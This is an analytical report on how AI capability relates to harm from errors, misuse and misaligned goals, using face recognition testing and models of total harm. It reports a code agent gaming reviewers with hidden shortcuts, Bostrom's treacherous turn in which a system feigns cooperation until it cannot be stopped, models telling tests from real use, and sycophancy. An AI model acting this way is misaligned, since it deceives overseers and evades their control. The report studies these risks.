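# Does greater AI capability reduce harm from errors and increase harm from misuse and misaligned goals?

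## Three kinds of AI harm and what capability could change

Face recognition software reduces a photograph of a face to a set of measurements and compares them with those of other faces. Police use it to identify strangers in images. When it picks the wrong person, officers may arrest someone who had nothing to do with the crime. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of the help that chatbots give with surveillance tools, mentions one such arrest, of a Black man in the United States. It also lists a different harm from the same technology, the suppression of political opposition. The European Court of Human Rights, in its *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), ruled against Russia in a case of this kind, in which the authorities had used face recognition on a man who held a solo demonstration in the Moscow underground.

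Suppose engineers make the software more accurate. It mixes up fewer strangers, so fewer innocent people are arrested by mistake, but it also finds the demonstrator more reliably. Engineers can't get the first effect without the second by working on accuracy alone. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) gives an early warning that better performance in any context can make a system more useful for oppression.

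Many people assume that AI does more harm as it becomes more capable. Others think that greater capability removes harm from errors but increases harm from bad purposes. Testing either view requires first separating these kinds of harm, then specifying what "more harm" means.

### Three ways to do harm

Capability is how well an AI system can do a range of tasks, whatever the purpose. It is not really a single quantity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls present capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail on simpler ones. A general score is still useful for comparing systems, as long as nobody assumes it describes performance on every task.

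Error-driven harm happens because a system fails at what its users and makers wanted it to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Misuse is harm caused by a person using a working system to hurt others. For example, a fraudster might use an AI program to imitate someone's voice convincingly in a scam call.

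Goal-driven harm happens when a system competently pursues an aim its makers or users did not want. Shah and colleagues imagine a code-writing system whose makers reward it for every change accepted into the finished product. It learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Its users get software that passes review and breaks later.

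Shah and colleagues call these three mistakes, misuse and misalignment. They add a fourth group, structural risks, for harms that arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single party is at fault. Structural risks fall outside the rival view as its supporters usually put it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses one category, "malfunctions", for both unreliable answers and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. That grouping suits many purposes but would be a problem here, because if unreliability falls with capability while the danger of losing control rises, readers could not see either change in the overall trend for malfunctions.

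Misuse and goal-driven harm together make up intent-driven harm. The intent is a person's purpose in misuse and an AI system's unwanted aim in goal-driven harm, though the term does not imply that AI systems have human intentions. We group the two because an AI system's skill makes both more dangerous. For example, a system that is bad at assisting fraud or at scheming is less dangerous than one that is good at it.

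Misuse and goal-driven harm may respond differently to capability. In misuse, a person already has a harmful purpose, and the system supplies expertise or labour they lacked. Goal-driven harm requires an unwanted aim to arise in the system, and more capability could affect that aim as well as the system's skill. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list the argument that smarter AI systems will be more moral, by analogy with a reported link between intelligence and cooperative behaviour in people, and the reply that sociopaths can be intelligent and know the moral rules. They regard such arguments as a poor substitute for measurement, which seems right.

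A remedy for misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. Alignment means getting a system to use its abilities as people intend, and a system that reliably follows instructions will follow a criminal's unless something else stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

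### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way when it could, as distinct from whether it is able to. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They start from a standard model in psychological testing, in which the chance of succeeding at a task is

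P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the capability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance climbs. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and any increase in θ raises it. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and the other falling at an upper limit:

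P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The curve rises to that peak and then falls. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, even if both are excellent at arithmetic.

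Neither more nor less of a propensity, then, is always better, and skill at tasks does not guarantee that a system's tendencies are at the right level. *PropensityBench* (2025) concludes that developers should aim for safe tendencies directly rather than wait for them to emerge from general capability.

Goal-driven harm requires both a propensity for harmful behaviour and the ability to carry it out. A system that is inclined to evade its supervisors but too weak to do so causes little damage. If its ability grows and its propensity stays the same, harm increases. For this reason, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that propensities are becoming more important, because lack of ability is becoming less of a barrier to dangerous behaviour. But if developers reduce the propensity faster than the ability grows, a more capable system can do less goal-driven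 harm than its predecessor.

### The three hypotheses

Each hypothesis compares a less capable system with a more capable one in the same job, with the same amount of use and the same safeguards.

1. The monotonic hypothesis: harm of every kind rises with capability. Monotonic means moving in one direction only, so more capability never means less harm.
2. The optimistic hypothesis: harm of every kind falls with capability.
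3. The split hypothesis: error-driven harm falls with capability and intent-driven harm rises.

The EU's AI Act includes something close to the monotonic hypothesis. Its *Recital 110* says that systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". The recital also names reliability, fairness and security among the conditions that influence those risks, so it is less crude than that phrase suggests. A single well-documented kind of harm that fell because systems became more capable would count against the hypothesis as stated above. A defender could then claim that total harm still rises because growth in misuse outweighs the fall in errors. That version is much harder to refute, because testing it requires the sizes of the effects as well as their directions, and a common scale for harms as different as a wrongful arrest and a tracked dissident. If harm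 had no relation to capability at all, the monotonic hypothesis would technically hold but be of no interest.

Strong evidence against the optimistic hypothesis would be people using a strong system to do damage they could not do with a weak one, or a system pursuing an unwanted aim more effectively as it improved. Supporters of the hypothesis can fairly reply to the first that capability helps defenders as well as attackers, and Shah and colleagues treat the balance between the two as unsettled in some areas, such as evading surveillance. An experiment that gives the system only to the attacker therefore cannot show whether greater capability increases harm from misuse overall.

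Ren and colleagues state most of the split hypothesis when they write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could cause more harm in malicious hands. Shah and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer accidents. They write that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, so making systems more capable is a major part of the remedy.

Even a very capable AI system may decide badly if it lacks important information. Doctors, for example, often pass on important facts by word of mouth, which a system that reads only the digital records would miss. There are also mistakes that only a capable system can make. Shah and colleagues imagine a research AI that develops mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, without realising the danger. Harm from such errors grows with capability.

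If harm from errors stays level or rises as systems get better at the same job, that would count against the first half of the split hypothesis, and if harm from misuse or misaligned goals stays level or falls, that would count against the second. Either half could be wrong on its own. If harm from misuse rises with capability but harm from misaligned goals does not, dividing harms into only two groups is too coarse.

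### Why a rate is not a harm

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of uses. The harm that people actually suffer depends on two further things:

total harm = number of uses × errors per use × average harm per error.

In a hypothetical example, a police force runs 1,000 face searches a year with software that names the wrong person in 2% of them, which produces 20 wrong names. It then buys a better program that errs in 0.2% of searches and, pleased with it, runs 50,000 searches a year, which produces 100 wrong names. The error rate has fallen to a tenth, but five times as many people are under false suspicion.

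Exposure is how often a system is used and how much harm an error can do in the settings where it is used. The harm per error can change even if the system is used just as often. Shah and colleagues expect the harm from mistakes to increase significantly as AI systems become agents, which act in the world rather than only answering questions. For example, a system that runs a power grid can burn out a line by taking a wrong action, whereas a wrong answer about that line would waste an engineer's time.

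Better performance may itself cause wider use, which exposes more people to the technology. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of face recognition, argues that institutions able to call their systems "more accurate" can use that to justify extending them into areas where people find it hard to object. The argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how institutions behave.

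Exposure can also grow without any increase in capability. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are concerned about slight biases, such as a chatbot's tendency to argue one side of a political question. Such a bias hardly matters in one conversation, but in a popular model it might shift public opinion over millions of them, even if the model is not especially capable.

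Total harm can therefore rise after a better system appears even if capability reduces errors, so a falling error rate does not show that people are safer. The three hypotheses hold use fixed to isolate the effect of capability. One reasonable objection is that this understates the harm capability causes, because wider use is one of its most predictable effects. Under a version of the split hypothesis that allowed use to grow, harm from errors could rise with capability even as each use became safer.

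### Cases that fit more than one kind

Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many real risks combine several causes or don't fit any category. In this report, cases on the border between error and misaligned goals are the hard ones to classify.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by flattering a user who asks for an honest opinion of an essay. Flattery is a bad answer to that request, so it looks like an error, but the system may be doing competently what its training rewarded, because people who rate chatbot answers during training may prefer the ones that agree with them. If so, a more capable system might be better at flattery.

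A biased hiring tool could fall under any of the three kinds of harm. Suppose a program ranks job applicants and marks women down. If the firm wanted the best candidates, the program has made an error. If the program learned to reproduce the firm's past decisions, it may be succeeding at the wrong goal. If a manager knows about the bias and keeps the program for that reason, the case is misuse. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a similar system that assigns staff to tasks. It can find the best allocation when age and gender play no part, but allocates unfairly when they do. Making the system better at allocation would not obviously make it fair.

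Shah and colleagues classify such cases by the reason for the harmful output. The output is misaligned if the reason lies in the system or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it, and a mistake if the reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. Their example of a mistake is a joke about death told to a user who happens to be at a funeral. Sycophancy and biased loan decisions are both misalignment under this rule. The rule is clear but broad. It also counts as misalignment the errors of a face-recognition program that confuses members of some group because its training photographs included few of them, though it would be odd to describe that program as pursuing an aim. The definition of goal-driven harm given above is narrower and treats the program's failures as errors.

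We have to classify harms by how they came about, before looking at how they change with capability. Counting harms as error because they shrink with capability, and as intent because they grow, would make the split hypothesis true by definition. Where sycophancy or bias could fit either category, it is sensible to check whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

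Theoretical models show which assumptions lead to which trend, but not whether those assumptions hold. Repeated tests of face recognition provide some of the cleanest evidence on error because testers have given successive programs the same task over many years. However, these tests measure errors on stored photographs, not arrests. Reports of wrongful arrests and of surveillance establish that the harm occurs, but they seldom include the number of searches that led to no harm.

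Ren and colleagues compute a general capability score for each language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and check whether models that rank high on it also rank high on a given safety test. This can show which safety scores rise or fall with capability, but it cannot establish that capability caused the change, since a company that builds a stronger model may also have given it more safety training.

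Experiments on misuse compare people who have an AI system with people who have, for example, only the internet. The difference between the groups shows how much the system helps someone willing to attempt harm, but the number of such people remains unknown. Experiments on goal-driven harm place a system in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that realistic tests of this kind are difficult to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use. Cases in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests are less artificial, but they are few and unplanned.

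Incident databases cover the widest range of harms but are the least reliable source for trends, because they count only reported incidents and rarely record how much the AI systems were used. Crash statistics for self-driving cars are an exception when they include the distance driven, since the same records then show both total crashes and crashes per mile.

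## Theoretical arguments about how total harm changes with capability

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against concluding that smarter AI is safer AI just because self-driving cars crash less often with each new version. His argument, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, starts with a story about driverless vehicles.

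### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In the story, AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, industrial robots and military vehicles. Mostly this goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's errors of judgment. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems with more common sense. Engineers build the smarter systems, and cars then have fewer accidents and military robots cause less collateral damage. The public concludes from good data that the smarter an AI system is, the safer it is.

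A research group then starts to build a machine with general intelligence. The researchers test it in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world, and its behaviour inspires more confidence as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects faces a history of false alarms, a clear safety trend and excellent test results. Objectors also face pressure from industries with money at stake and researchers who have waited decades for this, though neither pressure is evidence about safety. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

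Bostrom sums up the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls the change in the system's behaviour the treacherous turn. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. The system has a final goal that differs from what its makers want.
2. While it is weak, people can shut it down, so cooperating with them serves its goal better than open conflict.
3. As it becomes more intelligent, it cooperates more convincingly.
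4. Once nobody can stop it, cooperation no longer serves its goal, and it pursues the goal directly.

If all four hold, good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about how it will behave when it is strong, because a system with good goals and one with bad goals would both pass the tests. Bostrom presents this as possible but gives no probability for it.

A treacherous turn doesn't always require a plan to deceive. Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this as intended, by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that it could achieve the same goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, distinguishes Bostrom's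 scenario from a related one called the sharp left turn, in which a system's abilities carry over to many new areas but the properties that kept it aligned do not.

In Bostrom's story, the truck and the drone cause harm through errors, while the released machine causes harm through its goals. The public mistakenly treats a trend in one kind of harm as evidence about the other. The story doesn't include misuse, so even if the argument succeeds, it supports the split hypothesis only for errors and misaligned goals.

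### Replies to Bostrom

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the "sordid stumble" as an alternative to Bostrom's account. He argued that deceiving skilled evaluators is difficult, so a system with bad aims would probably reveal them through clumsy misbehaviour before it learned to hide them. Which of them is right depends largely on how long this clumsy stage would last and how obvious the bad aims would be during it. *Treacherous Turn* gives a reason to doubt that developers would get much warning. Many tasks reward a system for being more generally capable, while relatively few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has.

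Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reply that organisations do not hand important decisions to untried systems. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is a good reply to fears about systems that lack common sense, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose system passes the early tests because it understands what people want to see.

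Narayanan and Kapoor deal with that case separately. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. Developers can inspect a system's internals, and although better AI makes deception easier, it also helps developers detect it. The sponsor example shows a limit to this approach, because there is no deception to detect before the system identifies electrodes as an option. Until then, its badly specified goal has produced good behaviour.

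Another objection is that no test result could count against the argument, because Bostrom can explain any good behaviour as that of a system waiting for a chance to act on its real goals. This objection is fair if behaviour is the only evidence. But researchers can also study whether capable systems form unwanted goals at all, for example by checking whether a model's failures are scattered or consistently serve some wrong aim. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the system has such a goal, and the story of the trucks and the sandbox gives no evidence for that assumption.

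### A simple model of total harm

Total harm can fall and then rise even if no AI system ever changes its behaviour. All this takes is for one kind of harm to shrink while another grows. With errors and misuse only,

total harm = (uses × error rate × harm per error) + (misuse attempts × success rate × harm per success).

The table applies this formula to three versions of an imaginary AI system, from the least capable (stage A) to the most capable (stage C). The numbers are invented, and one unit of harm is the damage one ordinary error does.

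| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Harm per error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm from errors | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Misuse attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate of misuse | 1% | 30% | 80% |
| Harm per success | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm from misuse | 1,000 | 30,000 | 800,000 |
| Total harm | 51,000 | 32,000 | 801,000 |

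From stage A to stage B, harm from errors falls by 48,000 units and harm from misuse rises by 29,000, so the total falls. At stage B, errors cause only 2,000 units of harm, so perfect accuracy could prevent no more than that. Harm from misuse can grow much more because, although its success rate can't exceed 100%, there is no obvious limit to the harm each success can cause.

This pattern depends on the numbers assumed. If the stage A system had made errors in only 0.5% of uses, its total would have been 6,000 units and harm would have risen at every stage, as the monotonic hypothesis predicts. If there had been ten misuse attempts instead of 1,000, the totals would have been 50,010, then 2,300, then 9,000. Harm would still have risen at the last stage, but the most capable system would have done less than a fifth of the damage of the least capable one. Much of the stage C total also comes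 from assuming that each successful misuse becomes ten times as harmful, and without that assumption it would be 81,000. The model therefore can't establish whether a turning point exists or where it is, but it does show which quantities someone would have to measure to find out.

Goal-driven harm adds a third term of the same form:

goal-driven harm = uses × propensity × success rate × harm per success.

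Propensity here is the share of uses in which the system pursues an unwanted aim. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, which gives 100 attempts in a million uses. Assume also that these attempts succeed as often and do as much damage as human misuse. Goal-driven harm is then 100 units at stage A, 3,000 at stage B and 80,000 at stage C. To keep this harm at 100 units, developers would have to reduce the propensity 800-fold by stage C.

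Bostrom argues that the propensity may depend on the success rate. A system that expects to fail doesn't try, so tests at stages A and B might measure a propensity of zero even though the system would act on its aim at stage C. If that is right, researchers can't predict goal-driven harm at stage C by extrapolating from the earlier stages.

### When fewer errors mean less harm

The table holds use constant, but people tend to use a better system more. If they used the stage B system ten times as much, its errors would cause 20,000 units of harm. With misuse unchanged, the total would be 50,000 units, which would erase nearly all the improvement since stage A.

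Write U for the number of uses, e for the error rate and h for the harm per error, with subscripts for the older and newer systems. Harm from errors falls only if

(U_new / U_old) × (h_new / h_old) < e_old / e_new.

Total harm from errors falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the product of the growth in use and the growth in harm per error. Suppose harm per error stays constant. Between stages A and B the error rate falls 25-fold, so use could grow 25-fold before harm from errors returned to its old level. Between stages B and C the error rate only halves, from 0.2% to 0.1%, so a doubling of use would cancel the gain, even though the improvement may be very difficult to engineer.

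People may use a system more as it becomes more reliable. Suppose use is proportional to (1/e)^k, where e is the error rate and k measures how strongly use responds to a lower error rate. If harm per error is fixed, harm from errors is proportional to e^(1−k). As the system improves, this harm falls if k is less than 1, stays level if k equals 1 and rises if k is greater than 1. In the tenfold example, k is about 0.7. Its value surely differs between settings. A hospital has a limited number of patients to scan, but a police force that can search a million faces at almost no cost may find new reasons to do so.

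Harm per error can also rise because people become worse at catching errors. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how this happens in industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic controller and takes over if it fails. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an operator whose controller has worked well for a long time will monitor it badly. Manual skills and knowledge of the plant also fade without practice, yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

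Bainbridge calls it an impossible task for an operator to check the decisions of a machine that makes better decisions than the operator does. Managers installed the machine because human judgment was not good enough, yet they ask a human to judge whether its decisions are right.

Growth in use and loss of vigilance probably reduce the benefit of better accuracy more often than they cancel it. Suppose operators catch 90% of errors at stage A, so that errors go uncaught in 0.5% of uses. At stage B the system errs in only 0.2% of uses, so fewer errors per use would get through even if operators caught none. But if use also grew tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, uncaught errors would rise from 5,000 to 20,000. The two effects are much worse together than either is alone.

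Bainbridge's paper is a short piece of reasoning about industrial control, with examples from aviation. It suggests that operators practise on simulators or run the plant by hand for part of each shift, and that designers build automatic alarms and systems that fail obviously. These remedies cost money, and Bainbridge suspects that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training. Managers may find that spending hard to justify when the error rate is low.

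People may also take more risks on purpose. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars would drive faster or less carefully because an accident would harm them less. He concluded that American safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, and some of his data suggested that they had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. Later studies of seat belts mostly found a smaller effect or none, so extra risk-taking does not always cancel the whole safety gain. But even a partial offset could matter for AI. A company that buys a more accurate system for reviewing loan applications can keep its human reviewers, so that applicants benefit from fewer errors, or it can dismiss the reviewers to save money. The second choice would harm applicants rather than the company, much as riskier driving harmed pedestrians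 in Peltzman's account.

The model also assumes that each error causes harm separately. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters in which several small failures combined in unforeseen ways, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that such accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

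A small calculation shows why this matters for AI. Suppose an accident happens whenever any two parts of a system fail at once, and that parts fail independently. With n parts and an error rate of e, the expected number of failing pairs is

n(n − 1)/2 × e².

If ten parts each fail 5% of the time, independently of one another, there are on average 0.11 pairs of failing parts. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.2% but connect 250 parts, the average is 0.12, so by this measure the system is no safer even though each part is 25 times as reliable. Copies of one AI model might do worse than this, because they could all make the same mistake at once. But most pairs of failures in a real system are harmless, and researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that run complex, tightly linked systems with very few accidents. Perrow's theory gives a reason to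 examine how AI systems are connected, but it doesn't imply that connecting them must increase harm from errors.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, states that people will increasingly use AI systems to cause harm as the systems become more capable. The numbers in the table are consistent with this, but only because they are based on the assumption that attackers get a better system and nothing changes for anyone else.

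Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides grow stronger together. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and a unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The two sides search independently, and once the defender has found a flaw the attacker can't use it. The expected number of zero days is

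min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. If both sides put in the same effort x, and x is no greater than N, this becomes x(1 − x/N), which rises until x reaches N/2 and then falls. For a program with ten flaws, one unit of effort on each side gives the attacker 0.9 zero days, five units give 2.5, nine units give 0.9 again and ten give none. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so most of what the attacker finds are zero days, but at high effort the defender has found nearly every flaw.

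Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as equivalent to more effort, so their model is relevant to AI capability. If the model holds, harm from this kind of misuse first rises with capability and later falls. Total harm could then fall as errors decline, rise as attackers improve, and fall again as defenders catch up, a pattern that none of the three hypotheses describes.

The later fall depends on assumptions in the model that may fail. One is that no new flaws appear during the search, but programmers write new code all the time, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Another is that a flaw is closed once a defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a repair and everyone has to install it. Delay can greatly change the result. If both sides put eight units of effort into the ten-flaw program, the attacker gets 1.6 zero days.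 If the defender is still at two units when the attacker reaches eight, the attacker gets 6.4. Defenders would benefit if automated tools tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, because the attacker would have fewer left to exploit.

The same rise and fall should appear in other conflicts that meet four conditions. First, a defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there. Second, the defender eventually has enough resources to cover every point. Third, until then, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, an attack does real damage if it gets through at any point and fails if it is stopped at every point.

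Missile attacks on a ship don't seem to meet these conditions. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and any missile that gets through hits the ship. If each side fires ten, two get through on average, and if each side fires 100, 20 do. The defender can't fill the sky with missiles, because they would interfere with each other. So growth on both sides helps the attacker at every scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against swarms of drones could go either way.

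The software result doesn't automatically apply to fraud, disinformation and biological attacks, because there is no list of flaws that defenders could finish fixing, or at least nobody has drawn one up. In the invented example, defenders would need to cut the success rate at stage C from 80% to 5% just to bring total harm back to the 51,000 units of stage A.

Harm need not rise steadily even as attackers' advantage grows. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worst when the balance between attack and defence is intermediate, because they then spend heavily on weapons and fight large wars when deterrence fails. When attackers have a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. This result depends on each side being able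 to deter the other with its own arms, so it has little bearing on misuse where the victim can't do so, such as telephone fraud against a pensioner.

### Deployment and institutions

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think such arguments give capability too large a role. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that its risks arise mainly when people put it to use. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system has little power if its owner gives it no access to money, machinery or other computers. Bostrom and those who share his worry doubt that people can keep capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting power is more promising, and would do it with methods engineers already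 use, such as audits, circuit breakers and giving each program access only to what it needs.

They expect accidents to depend on the incentives of the companies that use AI. Their example is the self-driving car industry, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did well, while Cruise lost its licence to operate and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason. Social media companies faced weaker pressure, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than an injury to a car. Two equally capable systems could therefore do very different amounts of harm in two industries. The mechanism is believable, but a handful of companies can't establish how strong the effect is.

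On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. They therefore consider making the model refuse harmful requests an unreliable defence, and put more trust in email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which reduce the success rate of misuse without changing the model.

Much of this is compatible with the split hypothesis, which compares systems with use and safeguards held fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that in real life, use and safeguards vary most and matter most. In the model's terms, they expect institutions to change the number of uses, the harm per error and the success rate of misuse more than capability does. That could be true even if capability has exactly the effects that the split hypothesis predicts.

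Their critics doubt that institutions will have the time or control this requires. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects might not stay gradual. Bostrom's story also has a long, reassuring period that is a poor guide to what follows.

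In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still think the pace of societal transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They also want resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks.

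The most important concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) is that attackers do not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from the history of automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person. These tools have been freely available for years and became mainly defensive. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period in the early internet when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at particular risk because many have weak defences.

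This concession makes slow adoption less reassuring. Slow adoption limits harm from errors, since a system that nobody has installed can't make mistakes. But defenders are mostly organisations, so it also delays their defences, as in the ten-flaw program when the attacker moved first. A hospital might take three years to improve its security, while attackers could use the new model against it from the day of its release.

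## Repeated tests of face recognition: error rates and demographic gaps

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested developers' face recognition software for well over a decade. Its results show how often the software fails on stored photographs and which groups the failures affect most.

### How NIST tests an algorithm

Developers submit software to NIST, which runs it on photographs they never see, so they can't tune their software to the test. In 2018 the collection contained 26.6 million photos. Many submissions are prototypes, though, and NIST doesn't test the finished products that police forces and airports buy.

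Face recognition software compares two photos and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system treats the photos as showing the same person if their score reaches it. The scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold chosen for one algorithm does not apply to another.

In one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or walks through a passport gate. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 pairs of photos that each show one person, and 50 pairs score below the threshold for a match. The false non-match rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The tester then runs a million pairs that each show two different people, and 20 score at or above the threshold. The false match rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

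Raising the threshold would reduce the 20 false matches but increase the 50 missed matches. Software that rejects everybody would have a false match rate of zero. A fair comparison of two algorithms therefore holds one error rate fixed and compares the other.

In a search, also called one-to-many, the software looks for one face in a whole database. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return somebody anyway. If the software makes N independent comparisons, each with a false match rate of f, then

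false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to N × f when that product is small.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) applies this to a casino with a database of 500 known cheats and software that falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would set off about five. Some developers organise the database so that the software doesn't have to compare a photo with every face. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) warns that the formula doesn't apply to those algorithms, and that for some of them the false alarm rate hardly rises as the database grows.

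Police investigators have often used no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and an officer decides whether any of them is the right person. If the person isn't in the database, every face it returns is wrong, however accurate the software is.

### The fall in missed matches

NIST (2018) reported that 5% of searches failed in its 2010 evaluation, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. A search failed if the person was in the database but the software didn't return the matching photo. Nearly all the improvement came after 2014, as developers adopted convolutional neural networks, which learn to distinguish faces by training on large numbers of images. By 2018, about 25 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from 2014, although accuracy still varied widely across the industry.

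Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist who has led much of this work, asked in June 2026 whether face recognition was "a solved problem". In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) compared the scores that four algorithms gave two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. To accept the pair, one algorithm from 2014 would have needed a threshold so low that 48% of pairs of strangers also passed. Another from 2014 would have needed a threshold that let through 0.2% of pairs of strangers. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, gave the Lennon photographs scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

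Grother answered his own question by saying that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leading ones, the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, and the image is unmanipulated and reasonably clear. Twins are still a problem, as are children, because their faces change quickly. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photo showed them in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later.

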